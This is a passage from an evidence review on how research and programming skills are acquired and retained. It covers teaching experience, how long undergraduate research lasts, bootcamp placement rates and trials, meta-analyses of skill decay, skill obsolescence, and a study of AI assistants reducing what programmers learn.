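A smaller study suggests that students can also improve at research design by helping others with theirs. *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills* (Feldon, Peugh and colleagues, 2011) compared 49 graduate students who both taught and did research with 46 who only did research. Each student wrote a research proposal in early autumn and revised it by late spring without feedback from the research team. At least two raters scored each version.

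The students who taught improved more on two of ten skills, writing testable hypotheses and designing experiments. The analysis adjusted for their first proposal, their earlier research experience and two tests of scientific reasoning. The size of the benefit is unclear, because the paper reports effect sizes of 0.40 and 0.48 in its text but 0.58 and 0.63 in its figure captions. With a strict correction for ten comparisons, the result for experimental design (p = 0.002) would remain significant, and the result for hypotheses (p = 0.006) would narrowly miss significance.

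Feldon and colleagues argue convincingly that teaching may provide more practice in design than research does, at least early on. A new research assistant usually joins a project after someone else has chosen the question and the method. Someone who helps a class of undergraduates with their own investigations has to think through many questions and designs in a year and explain the reasoning aloud. However, students weren't randomly assigned to teach, and the study ended in the same academic year, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted.

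### The length of undergraduate research

Undergraduate research placements last from a summer to several years. Most evidence favours longer placements, but much of it relies on students' own ratings. In *Undergraduate research experiences* (2015), Linn, Palmer and colleagues reviewed 60 studies from 2010 to 2014. More than half relied entirely on surveys or interviews, and only four directly measured gains in research ability or understanding.

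The few studies with direct measures found little or no gain after a year. In that year, students typically learn to set up the laboratory's experiments and collect data, but can rarely connect the analysis to a research question. Linn and colleagues draw on Thiry and colleagues (2012), who compared the gains that new and experienced student researchers reported. Habits such as patience and initiative began to appear only in the third semester. Some students in their second year were also interpreting findings and proposing new questions. But students who dislike research or do badly at it tend to leave, so those who remain in the third semester would look better than beginners even if nobody had improved.

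Self-ratings can also mislead about when students gain skills. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program* describes a survey in which students rated their skills four times over two years. Their ratings for statistics and data analysis peaked after the first summer, fell by the end of the first year, and then rose again. An evaluation that ended in September would have made the training look successful. The most likely reason for the drop is that students overestimated themselves after the summer and then found out how much they didn't know.

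The same paper also used self-ratings to measure research skill, and the two-year students scored only 0.28 points higher than the one-year students on a six-point scale. Publications are a firmer measure. Of the two-year students, 26 percent published something, compared with 10 percent of the one-year students, but the two-year students had twice as long to do it.

Degrees and enrolment are objective outcomes, but they measure persistence rather than skill. Rodenbusch and colleagues (2016) studied a research programme for first-year undergraduates in Texas. Students who completed all three semesters were more likely than similar students to earn a science degree and to graduate within six years. *Faculty curriculum development to open the gates to STEM* (2026) found that students whose introductory courses included research were more likely to stay in science, and that the difference was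 larger after two years than after one. Both studies matched participants with similar non-participants, which removes some of the selection effect but can't fully account for the determination it takes to finish three semesters.

The best evidence that longer experience leaves students with measurable skill comes from Gilmore and colleagues (2015), who had raters score research proposals by first-year graduate students. Those who had done research as undergraduates scored higher on most parts of the proposal, and scores rose with the number of semesters they had spent doing research. Much of that experience was in an earlier degree, so the result is also evidence about retention and transfer. However, it is a correlation, and keen students both sign up for more semesters and write better proposals.

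None of this evidence separates the effect of time from the effect of mentoring. A student who meets a mentor weekly has ten conversations in a summer and about 45 in three semesters, so longer programs also provide more mentoring. Linn and colleagues conclude that both matter. They also report that postdocs and graduate students mostly help undergraduates with technical matters, while professors are more likely to work with them on reasoning. That seems to conflict with the PhD results, where the presence of active postdocs predicted better hypotheses and designs on paper. Perhaps a PhD student already knows enough to argue with a postdoc about a design, while an undergraduate still needs to learn how the equipment works.

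A full-time mentored fellowship such as MATS could fit 45 mentoring conversations into ten weeks. If mentoring is what matters, the fellowship might achieve much of what three semesters do. But meeting more often can't shorten the long wait to find out whether an idea was good.

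## Coding bootcamps and what their job figures show

Some of the studies of research students tried to measure research skill, but coding bootcamps usually advertise a job-placement rate, the share of students who found work after the course. A high rate could reflect skill, since employers presumably want competent programmers, but it also depends heavily on how the bootcamp calculates it. Even an accurate rate doesn't show how many graduates would have found the same jobs without the course.

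### How a placement rate is built

Suppose 100 people start a bootcamp and 75 finish. Ten of the 75 say they aren't looking for work, perhaps because they are starting a degree, which leaves 65. Six months later, 45 of those 65 answer the bootcamp's survey. Among the 45, 26 have full-time programming jobs, six do occasional freelance coding, and four work for the bootcamp as teaching assistants. The bootcamp counts all 36 as employed, divides by the 45 who answered, and publishes a placement rate of 80 percent.

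Suppose an auditor traces all 100 entrants and counts only full-time programming jobs. She finds four more among the 20 people who ignored the survey, and no programming work among anyone else. That brings the total to 30 jobs for 100 entrants, or 30 percent.

Most of the difference between the two rates comes from leaving people out. If the auditor also counted the freelancers and teaching assistants, her rate would rise only to 40 percent. Neither rate is false, but the auditor's is more useful to someone deciding whether to enrol, because they can't know in advance whether they will finish.

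Admissions affect a bootcamp's job-placement rate before any teaching starts. *Coding Bootcamps for Youth Employment*, by Mulas, Paradi-Guilford and colleagues, describes a trial in Medellín, Colombia, in which 903 people applied for a 12-week bootcamp and 417 met the minimum criteria. A lottery picked the students, of whom 120 began, 108 finished and 99 attended enough classes to earn a certificate. If 60 certificate holders had then found jobs, the bootcamp could have advertised a placement rate of 50 percent based on everyone who started, or 61 percent based only on certificate holders.

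### BloomTech

BloomTech, called Lambda School until 2022, is a well-documented case of misleading placement rates. It taught web development, data science and similar subjects in courses of six to nine months. Most students paid through an income-share agreement. Those who later earned over $50,000 a year in a related job owed 17 percent of their pay for 24 months, up to a total of $30,000. The school said it made money only when its students did, so they had a reason to trust its job figures.

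The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, acted against BloomTech in April 2024. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024), the school claimed between 2017 and 2019 that 86 percent of its students were hired within six months, and later advertised rates of at least 71 percent. In private reports to investors, which used more accurate methods, it consistently gave a rate near 50 percent. For 2020 graduates, the rate was about 30 percent in the first half of 2021. The chief executive, Austen Allred, also tweeted that one cohort had reached a 100 percent hiring rate, then acknowledged in a private message that the sample was one student.

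The school often sold its income-share agreements to investors soon after students signed them, so it got paid whether or not the students found work. Internally, it hoped to eventually place 50 to 70 percent of students in jobs, but noted that it could make a profit placing fewer than half if it enrolled more people each month.

BloomTech and Allred settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the CFPB permanently banned the company from consumer lending. In a statement, the company called the process "frustrating" and said it was glad to move on (quoted in BestColleges' *Coding Bootcamp Disciplined for Deceiving Students, Lending Practices*).

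Even the accurate figure of 50 percent doesn't show how good the teaching was. Nearly half of BloomTech's students had no degree or professional qualification, while the average student on a coding course has at least a bachelor's degree. A school that places half of a group like BloomTech's in jobs may have taught its students more than one that places 80 percent of a class of graduates. Judging either school requires an estimate of what its students would have done without the course.

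### Randomised trials of short technical training

Randomised trials provide that estimate by offering places by lottery and comparing everyone offered a place, including those who drop out, with applicants who lost the lottery. The table combines results from Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025), Athey and Palikot's *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (2022), and the review of digital skills training in Freund, Novella and Rosas's *Bridging Skills and Employment* (2025).

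| Programme | Length | People | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, first trial | 15 weeks | 443 | 2 years | Earnings 32% higher in year 2 |
| Per Scholas, second trial | 15 weeks | 700 | 10 years | Earnings 14–15% higher in years 7 and 8, no clear gain in years 9 and 10 |
| Dare IT, Mentoring | 4 months | 302 | 12 months | 61% in technology jobs, against 46% |
| Dare IT, Challenges | 12 weeks | 425 | 12 months | 38% in technology jobs, against 27% |
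| Bootcamp, Medellín | 12 weeks | 281 | 6–7 months | No significant effect on employment |
| Bootcamp for women, Argentina and Colombia | 4–5 months, part-time | 402 offered a place, plus controls | 2–5 months | Coding jobs up 6.7 points, overall employment down 7.2 points |

Per Scholas, a non-profit in the Bronx, trains low-income adults for jobs such as help-desk technician. Its second trial was part of WorkAdvance, a test of four programmes that each trained people for particular industries. Over ten years, people offered a place earned about $42,000 more than the control group, and the programme cost under $6,000 per person. That is a large gain for 15 weeks of training, but Per Scholas was the only one of the four programmes still raising average earnings in 2017 and 2018, according to MDRC, the research organisation that ran the trial. Per Scholas screened out applicants who seemed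 unlikely to finish and those who could easily find a good job without help, so the same course might do less for a less carefully chosen group.

Other programmes for particular industries have also produced lasting gains. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that combine screening, job training and personal support, and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent after training. Arnold Ventures' *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2026) also covers Year Up, a full-time programme in information technology and finance for young adults. In a trial with 2,544 people, Year Up raised earnings by 30 percent in the seventh year. Because the programme lasts a year, this is weaker evidence for courses of a few months.

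Trials of coding bootcamps themselves are less encouraging, and none of the three in the review by Freund and colleagues lasted a full year. The Medellín trial had groups so small that it could reliably detect only a difference in employment of about 17 percentage points or more. Another trial tested an online bootcamp of about 400 hours in Peru. Up to nine months after training, the bootcamp had raised the share of people in entry-level technology jobs by 1.2 percentage points, with no average gain in formal employment or income.

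*Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment* (Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak, 2021) reports a trial in Argentina and Colombia in which a bootcamp improved women's coding skills and helped them into technology jobs. Overall employment fell, perhaps because some women turned down other work while they looked for a coding job. The bootcamp would therefore look successful if its placement rate counted only coding jobs, but harmful if it counted any job. The trial probably understates the benefit of bootcamps in general, because about a third of the control group enrolled in a different one.

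Early gains from bootcamps don't always last. In Chile, a bootcamp of 402 to 480 hours raised formal employment by about 8 percentage points and more than doubled formal earnings within six months of the start. A year after the programme, both effects had disappeared outside the capital region. The study compared applicants near the admission cut-off instead of assigning places by lottery, but its results still suggest that six months is too early to judge a bootcamp.

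Freund and colleagues describe two trials of much shorter courses with longer follow-ups. In Nigeria, 85 hours of training over ten weeks raised the share of graduates working in information and communications technology by 1.7 percentage points from a base of 6.4 percent after two years, but did not raise average income. In Peru, 70 hours of online courses raised entry-level technology employment by 0.2 points over a follow-up of up to three years. These effects are very small, though the courses were cheap or short compared with a bootcamp.

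According to the latest market figures in the review, about 66,000 people graduated from bootcamps in 2023, over 12 percent more than the year before, at an average cost of $14,000. The industry earned more than $800 million from training in 2024. Freund and colleagues think AI may reduce the number of junior programming jobs while raising demand for related skills, such as working with data. Per Scholas had recruited for its second trial by 2013, and Dare IT had recruited by early 2022, both before AI wrote much of the code at software companies. Their results are therefore a poor guide to a beginner's chances of getting a first programming job in 2026.

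### Skill, credentials and contacts

A short course can lead to a better job in at least three ways. It can teach people to do the work. Even if they learn nothing new, it can give them a certificate or portfolio that convinces an employer they can do it, or introduce them to someone who is hiring.

Dare IT, a Polish organisation that helps women move into technology, offers two programmes, Mentoring and Challenges. In Mentoring, participants meet weekly with a woman who works in technology, and mentors mostly emphasise making contacts. In Challenges, participants complete six assignments, one every two weeks, and finish with a portfolio project such as an app design. Both programmes expect applicants to have basic technical skills.

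Contacts seem to explain much of the benefit of Mentoring. Participants gained about 53 more LinkedIn connections than the control group, while Challenges had no detectable effect on the number of connections. Some mentees found jobs before the programme ended. Mentors with management experience raised their mentees' chances of a technology job by 26 percentage points, while other mentors had almost no effect. First-time mentors did about as well as those who had mentored before, which would be surprising if the benefit came mainly from good teaching.

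Challenges helped women with less than five years of work experience by 28 points and did not help those with more. Athey and Palikot argue that a portfolio matters most to people with little else on their CV. Improved skill alone explains this pattern less well, because a woman with ten years in another profession may have just as much to learn about programming. Still, the participants spent 12 weeks practising and getting expert feedback, so some of the gain could come from skill. Athey and Palikot acknowledge that neither programme isolates a single cause.

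The results come from LinkedIn profiles, and a programme that encourages networking might also encourage women to keep their profiles up to date. That could exaggerate the gains, but it wouldn't explain why women in Mentoring were less likely than the control group to list a new job outside technology. About half of Mentoring's effect seems to come from women holding out for technology jobs instead of taking other work.

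Mentoring also shows how strongly selection can affect a placement rate. Each mentor chose two applicants, and a lottery decided which of them got the place. Of the applicants who lost the lottery, 46 percent still found technology jobs within a year. Dare IT could truthfully have advertised a placement rate of 61 percent, although three-quarters of the participants who found jobs would probably have done so without the programme.

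The difference in technology employment between applicants whom mentors chose and those they did not was at least as large as the gain from mentoring. Among women whose profiles gave the month they started work, 43 percent of the control group had technology jobs after about a year, compared with 19 percent of applicants whom no mentor had chosen. Neither group had received mentoring, so this 24-point gap is a selection effect. It may be somewhat overstated, because the equivalent figure for all applicants outside the two experiments is 28 percent when women who gave only a year are included. The gap would then be about 18 points, compared with the 15 points that mentoring added.

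Employers' choices may similarly inflate the results of programmes that include a job placement. *Make IT Work* (Vooren, Haelermans and colleagues, 2022) studied Dutch graduates who spent six months retraining in programming and six months mainly in a paid internship. The graduates earned about €500 a month more than similar non-participants, and the gain lasted until the end of the three-year study. The study compared participants with applicants who had passed the entrance test but not started, so it was not a randomised trial, although Freund and colleagues list it as one. Applicants could start only if an employer had agreed to take them, and statistical matching can't fully account for what those employers saw in them.

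Internships may still be valuable. In a small study in Haiti that did not assign places by lottery, a 16-week data analytics bootcamp followed by a five-month internship raised employment by 34 percentage points about a year later. Three-quarters of the employed graduates were still at the company where they interned. In the United States, a 20-week course from LaunchCode raised earnings by $9,296 after 12 months, mostly among people who also completed an apprenticeship. Contacts with employers probably explain part of both results, but an internship also provides months of practice on real work.

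### Lasting pay and lasting skill

Bootcamp graduates who get programming jobs keep practicing, which makes it hard to infer lasting skill from lasting pay. Suppose two people finish a bootcamp with the same ability, and only one gets a programming job. Five years later, the one with the job will probably program much better and earn more, even if both would have forgotten most of the course without practice. That salary reflects five years of work far more than three months of training. The same problem affects career outcomes for alignment fellows, since those who get research jobs keep doing research.

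The ten-year results from Per Scholas fit this account. From the fifth year on, people offered training were no more likely to have a job than the control group, but they earned more until the eighth year. Katz and colleagues attribute the gains in WorkAdvance largely to moving people into better-paid industries and occupations. They think certifiable skills and easier entry for people from unusual backgrounds both helped. Someone who enters such an occupation can keep learning on the job long after forgetting the details of the course.

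A pay gap can shrink without anyone losing skills. Between the eighth and ninth years, average earnings rose by about 10 percent in the Per Scholas control group and by about 1 percent in the group offered training, so the gap narrowed even though the trainees' earnings didn't fall. The narrowing may also be partly chance, since Arnold Ventures notes that people's earnings spread out over time, which makes later differences harder to measure.

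Finding out whether the skill itself lasts requires testing it. Aramburu and colleagues tested it within five months of their bootcamp, but none of the trials described here reports a programming test a year or more after training. Such a test should include graduates who never got a programming job, because they have not had that work to keep them in practice.

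## Which skills fade fastest without use

Other fields have better evidence on skill loss. Psychologists have studied it in typists, pilots, surgeons and golfers since the early 1900s, and can now estimate how fast some skills fade without use.

### The loss per month

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) combines 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Each one compares people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period of little or no use. Performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, such as the number of errors, and by 0.06 on measures of speed and measures that mix the two. People had lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

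The monthly rate alone doesn't explain the 6.5 months. The average gain in accuracy from training was 1.49 standard deviations, so at 0.08 a month people would need more than nine months to lose half of it. The rest of the loss comes at the start. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, fitted a straight line to an earlier version of the data, and for accuracy the line starts at 0.25 instead of zero:

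$$\text{loss} \approx 0.25 + 0.078\,t$$

$t$ is the number of months without regular use. Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 10 points and a course raises the average trainee's score from 50 to 65, a gain close to the typical one for accuracy. The line predicts an average of about 60 after three months, 58 after six and 53 after twelve. The table gives the losses in standard deviations for the average gain on each type of measure.

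| Measure | Gain from training | Lost after 3 months | Lost after 6 months | Lost after 12 months | Share of gain left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 21% |
| Speed | 1.89 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 52% |
| Mixed | 2.47 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 46% |

If accuracy fell in a straight line, with people losing the same amount every month however much they had left, it would return to its level before training after about 16 months and then keep falling, which can't be right. If people instead lost half of their remaining gain every 6.5 months, they would still have 28 percent of the original gain after a year and 8 percent after two.

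The data can't show whether skills decline in a straight line or a curve. Nearly half of the 493 delays in Tatel's main analysis were shorter than a week, and only 29 were longer than six months. Curves fitted the accuracy data somewhat better, but they implied that people improve without practice at some delays, so Tatel kept the straight line. The 12-month figures are therefore much less certain than the 3-month ones.

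The share of the gain that remains also depends on how large the gain was. Someone who improved by 3 standard deviations and lost the same 1.18 in a year would keep 61 percent of the gain.

The meta-analysis covers only skills that involve physical movement, so these findings apply to research only by analogy. Its tasks include resuscitation, surgery, juggling, golf and firing a tank's gun, and it excludes multiple-choice tests and reciting the steps of a procedure. The tasks closest to research are typing and basic computer skills, but the hard part of programming is deciding what to type. According to a U.S. Navy report on classroom teaching, much of the research on memory loss has dealt with operating and maintaining equipment.

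Even for physical skills, the average may overstate how much people lose in real work. Tatel found that accuracy fell by about 0.16 standard deviations a month on laboratory tasks, such as tapping a finger sequence, but only about 0.05 on real-world tasks. At the slower rate, people would lose about 0.9 standard deviations in a year instead of 1.18. The real-world tasks were also more complex, so it's unclear whether realism or complexity explains the difference.

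### Disagreements between the reviews

Two earlier meta-analyses included mental tasks as well as physical ones, which makes them more relevant to research in one respect. The better known, Arthur and colleagues (1998), drew 189 data points from 53 articles. As Tatel summarises the results, people lost almost nothing on the day of training (*d* = −0.01) but about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. Cognitive skills faded more than physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), and accuracy faded more than speed (1.02 against 0.33). However, only about 2 percent of the data points came from delays of more than a year.

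A later review of workplace training, which Tatel also discusses, found a much smaller average loss of 0.38 across 111 effects. For delays of more than a day, the average loss ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear trend. This only weakly contradicts the steady decline in the newer data. The workplace review had no delays longer than 180 days, so it could hardly have found a trend over a year or two. Different studies also tested different tasks at each delay, which can easily hide a trend in a small collection.

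The reviews' estimates of skill loss differ most for the first week. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of about one standard deviation within seven days. Tatel repeated their analysis using only studies of physical skills from the same period, and found a loss of 0.13 in accuracy. For delays of six months to a year, the two estimates are close, at 1.03 and 1.12.

The difference most likely comes from the choice of tasks, because Arthur and colleagues included experiments in which people memorised nonsense syllables. Tatel's search also found more studies, which could account for some of the difference. If the tasks do explain the difference, a research trainee may lose memorised details within days, much faster than the line for physical skills predicts.

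In both the workplace review and Tatel's analysis, people generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones, which is more encouraging for research skills. Tatel suggests that complex tasks demand more attention and effort during training, which may make the learning last. But the complex tasks were ones such as surgical procedures, not open-ended research.

### Relearning and speed during the test

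People start relearning a skill as soon as a test begins, which can hide much of the loss. Suppose a trainee scored 90 percent on small coding tasks at the end of a course. A year later, she scores 40, 60, 75, 85 and 90 percent on a test of five tasks as she remembers the commands. A researcher who reports only her average of 70 percent would find a loss of 20 points, although she had lost 50 on the first task.

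Tatel used the score from the first attempt wherever a study reported it, but many studies reported only an average. In 378 of the 1,352 comparisons, people scored higher after the break than before it. Most of those breaks lasted a week or less, so people may still have been improving, but 122 were longer. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature*, a 2024 experiment, tested 150 people on four tasks, including two versions of air traffic control, and retested them a month later. Different ways of scoring the same retest led to biased conclusions about decay, especially when people were relearning.

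Whether the first attempt or the average matters more depends on the job. Someone giving resuscitation needs to get the first attempt right. A researcher can usually spend an afternoon relearning a tool, so her score after some relearning is often more useful than her score on the first attempt.

People can also trade speed for accuracy. A trainee who feels rusty may work slowly and check everything, making no more errors than before but taking three times as long. An untimed test would then show no loss. Among the 69 studies that measured both speed and accuracy, the loss on one was only weakly correlated with the loss on the other (0.16).

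Measured skill loss also depends on the instructions people are given. When researchers scored accuracy but had asked people to be fast, or both fast and accurate, the measured loss grew by an extra 0.08 standard deviations a month, which is as large as the average monthly loss. Instructions are unlikely to make a skill fade faster, so people were probably changing how carefully they worked.

### Learning it well in the first place

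Much of the older research on skill decay comes from the military and the space programme. Gawron (2019) reviews it in *The Doing* and cites a 1972 survey that found that performance at the end of training best predicted performance after a break. In one simulation of space missions, people who trained for 60 trials lost twice as much as people who trained for 120.

This seems to conflict with Rohrer and Taylor's result that six extra mathematics problems made no difference, but their students did the extra problems in a single session, on a method they could mostly use already. More training probably helps mainly when it makes people better at the task, rather than repeating what they can already do. Even then, the benefit can disappear with time. On a tracking task, people who had practised for eight hours were no better two years later than people who had practised for one hour.

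Better students remember more too, mostly because they learn more to begin with. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested 373 people who had taken a cognitive psychology course at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, between three months and ten years earlier. Students with better grades remembered more at every delay, but they didn't forget more slowly. Grades explained only about 5 percent of the differences in scores.

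### Continued use and later courses

Occasional use helps people retain a skill more than good grades do. In Tatel's analysis, people who had some opportunity to use a skill during the break lost 0.06 standard deviations less accuracy per month than people who had none, a difference equal to most of the average monthly loss. In some studies, the opportunity was only an earlier retention test. Having the opportunity had no clear benefit for speed.

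Willingham's *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?* (American Educator, 2015) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study suggesting that regular use can preserve problem-solving skill. Final-year students took an exam very similar to one they had taken in a compulsory first-year mechanics course. Biology majors had lost about 55 percent of their ability to solve the problems. Physics majors had lost none, although their understanding of the concepts had fallen by 25 percent. Students who like mechanics are more likely to choose physics, so interest rather than use may explain some of the gap.

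Bahrick and Hall (1991) studied how long people remember school mathematics. According to West (1991), in *Psychologist Examines Retention of Mathematical Knowledge*, they gave algebra and geometry questions to 1,726 people, from students to senior citizens. Some had taken algebra up to 74 years earlier.

People who took advanced college mathematics showed no loss of algebra even 50 years after their last course, including those who didn't need it in daily life. People who had done just as well in the high school course but took no college mathematics fell almost to the level of guessing. Grades and aptitude scores were the best predictors of how much people knew but barely affected how fast they forgot it, according to the abstract reproduced in Kitchen Table Math's *Remembering math forever* (2013).

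Bahrick's explanation is that later courses make students use their algebra repeatedly over several years. He told West he was fairly confident that simply teaching mathematics fewer times a week over more years would help students remember it far longer. The study doesn't establish that, because the people who took more courses also had more hours of practice. They may also have enjoyed mathematics more and kept using it in ways a questionnaire would miss. Bahrick accepted that the study was not an experiment, since nobody can control what people do for 50 years.

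Still, the two groups had done equally well in high school, so a difference in early ability can't easily explain such a large gap. For someone finishing a ten-week research programme, whatever she does next serves the same purpose as those college courses. A job or second project that uses the same methods for several years would probably help her retain her skills more than any change to the ten weeks.

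### How fast people relearn

People may retain part of a skill they can no longer perform. The 1972 survey that Gawron cites found that people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the trials they had originally needed to reach it. In another study, commercial pilots whose flying had deteriorated needed about 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to regain proficiency.

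The same happens with words. American Educator describes a study of former missionaries who had learned Japanese or Korean up to 45 years earlier. Researchers picked 16 words that each person had forgotten and retaught those words along with 16 invented ones. The missionaries learned the forgotten words much faster than the invented ones. Bjork and Bjork's theory predicts this, since a memory with low retrieval strength can still have high storage strength.

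A trainee who fails a coding test a year after her course may still have benefited from it. If she needs only two days to regain a level that first took her two weeks to reach, she has kept something valuable that the test score doesn't measure.

### Procedures, facts and concepts

Pilots and astronauts often lose their skill at procedures, which are fixed sequences of steps, sooner than their skill at continuous steering. In a spacecraft simulation that Gawron reviews, steering got only moderately worse during the first three months without practice. Performance on procedures was much worse after one month and dropped sharply again by the fourth. A study of instrument flying found the same difference after four months.

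Long procedures don't always fade quickly. People who had learned to run a painting line, which took 83 ordered steps and 24 settings, showed no significant loss after 70 days. Results also differ across the meta-analyses. Arthur and colleagues found that people kept fixed sequences better than continuous tasks, the workplace review found the opposite, and Tatel found no difference in accuracy. It seems reasonable to expect, though without much confidence, that long procedures will fade quickly.

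Conway and colleagues provide the best evidence on academic knowledge, because they tested several kinds of it in the same people.

| What former students had to do | Change between 3 months and 10 years after the course |
|---|---|
| Recall researchers' names | Fell until about 15 months, then levelled off |
| Recall concepts | Fell until about 39 months, then levelled off |
| Sort related concepts into groups | Fell until about 27 months, then levelled off |
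| Judge specific facts true or false | Small, steady decline |
| Judge general facts true or false | No steady decline |
| Answer questions on research methods and statistics | No decline, with about 75% correct |

People stayed above the level of guessing on all of these tests. According to Conway and colleagues, Bahrick found a similar pattern in *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), a study of 733 people who had learned Spanish at school. Their Spanish declined for about six years and then stayed fairly stable for decades. A straight line would therefore poorly describe how people forget academic knowledge over many years.

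The result for research methods is surprisingly good, and Conway and colleagues suggest that the knowledge lasted partly because students had used the methods in their own experiments. But the students had also met some of the material in earlier courses. Each question offered only two answers, so guessing would give 50 percent. A typical question asked whether an experiment with different people in each condition has a between-subjects or within-subjects design. Someone could easily remember the right term and still design a bad experiment. The first test also came three months after the exam, so it could not show how much students forgot before then.

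### A ranking of research skills

No study has compared how fast the different parts of research skill fade in the same people. The ranking below is based on evidence about other skills and some guesswork, and the last column shows which is which.

| Place | Skill | Example | Basis for the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fastest) | Exact syntax and multi-step procedures | The order of a function's arguments, or the steps for starting a job on a computing cluster | Data on flight procedures and researchers' names; inference for code |
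| 2 | Statistical detail | How to calculate a confidence interval | Some data on mathematical procedures; its place relative to syntax is inference |
| 3 | Concepts | Why an experiment needs a control condition | Data on psychology and mechanics students |
| 4 (slowest) | Research judgement | Whether a question is worth a month's work | Inference only |

Syntax comes first because it is arbitrary, much like the names of researchers. Nothing about a plotting function tells a programmer which argument comes first, so she can't work it out from what she does remember. (The function may also have changed by the time she returns to it, which is a separate problem from forgetting.)

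Statistical detail may fade as fast as any other research skill. Rohrer and Taylor found with their counting problems that a mathematical procedure learned by massed practice can fade badly within a month. Yet Conway's students could still recognise the right statistical term ten years later. A researcher is therefore likely to remember that her data are ordinal (she can rank them but not measure the distances between them) but forget how to run the appropriate test.

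Concepts have the strongest evidence of lasting. Conway's students forgot them more slowly than names on two kinds of test with different questions. But being forgotten more slowly than names is a fairly undemanding standard. The students still lost concepts for about three years before their scores levelled off, and MIT's biology majors lost about half of their understanding of mechanics.

Research judgement ranks last mainly because it relies on general principles, and Conway's students retained general facts well. People also keep using some of it whenever they read a paper critically. But there is a good argument for placing it higher, because designing an experiment requires people to see how ideas relate, and Conway's students got worse at grouping related concepts within about two years. A trainee may also leave a ten-week programme with so little judgement that there is hardly any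 to lose, in which case stable scores afterwards would not show that the skill lasts.

The skills that fade fastest are also the quickest to relearn. A researcher can look up a forgotten command in a minute and relearn a procedure in an afternoon. But she may need months of projects and feedback to recover her sense of which experiments are worth running, so even a slow loss of judgement could set her back more than forgetting all the syntax she learned.

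## Outdated tools and practice handed to AI

Training can lose its value even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a trainee takes a course on writing training loops, the code that feeds data to a neural network and adjusts it. A year later, she may have forgotten how to write one. Or she may remember how but work somewhere that leaves this code to AI agents. Or she may never have learned the skill, because an AI assistant wrote the loops for her during the course.

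A refresher session would help only if a trainee had forgotten a skill that people still need. If she never learned it, she needs the original lesson. A failed test a year later doesn't show whether she forgot the skill or never learned it, unless she also took a test without AI at the end of the course.

### Skills that employers stop wanting

The best evidence on outdated skills comes from graduates' pay. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used a nearly complete set of online job advertisements to measure how each occupation's required skills changed between 2007 and 2019. In their model, workers become more valuable as they learn on the job and less valuable as their skills become outdated, so an extra year of experience raises pay by less in occupations that change quickly.

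Graduates in computer science, engineering and business start with a pay advantage that shrinks quickly. An earlier version of the work, Deming and Noray's *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), found that the advantage of applied degrees in science and technology falls by more than half in the first ten years of work. If these graduates began by earning 40 percent more than others, they would be less than 20 percent ahead a decade later, even if their own pay had risen.

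Obsolescence may not explain all of this, because many graduates leave technical occupations during the same decade, and some probably leave for other reasons, such as a move into management. But the requirements of technical jobs also changed especially fast, as we would expect if skills were becoming outdated.

A fall of one half in ten years is about 7 percent a year. Forgetting is faster, since people in Tatel and Ackerman's meta-analysis lost half their gains in accuracy in about 6.5 months. At those rates, a trainee would lose more to forgetting than to outdated tools in the first year after a course. However, the job advertisement data end in 2019, and the tools of AI research have changed much faster since then than the average technical job did before.

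Alignment courses have had to change as the field has changed. ARENA replaced an early chapter on training models at large scale with one on evaluations, which test what a language model can do and tends to do. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily, are a less clear-cut case. Courses added them when they were a leading method in interpretability. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave them lower priority because a much simpler method had done better at detecting harmful requests. Someone who had learned to train one in 2024 could still do it, but one of the field's main teams now had less use for the skill.

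Comparing a new method with a simple one revealed the problem, and that habit is as useful as before. General principles like this probably go out of date more slowly than particular tools, and people seem to forget them more slowly too. Exact syntax goes out of date quickly and is quickly forgotten, so spending course time on refreshing it is hard to justify.

### Learning to code with an assistant

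A trainee who has an AI system do the exercises may finish a course without acquiring the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They gave a randomly chosen half a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions on request.

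Shen and Tamkin gave both groups up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio and told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding errors, but left out writing code because a programmer can easily fix syntax with a web search or an AI query.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper reports this as 17 percent, but 4.15 points out of 27 is 15 percent.) Because the groups were small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The estimate is larger than the average benefit of spaced practice in classrooms, so how trainees use AI could matter as much as the programme's timetable.

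The assistant also did not save a significant amount of time on average. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. But it did help people finish. All 26 programmers who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with the assistant were clearly faster, but the others had lost time on basic Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial.

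The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which gave them practice that the other group mostly missed. A course that uses AI to spare beginners frustrating bugs may therefore remove some of the most useful exercises.

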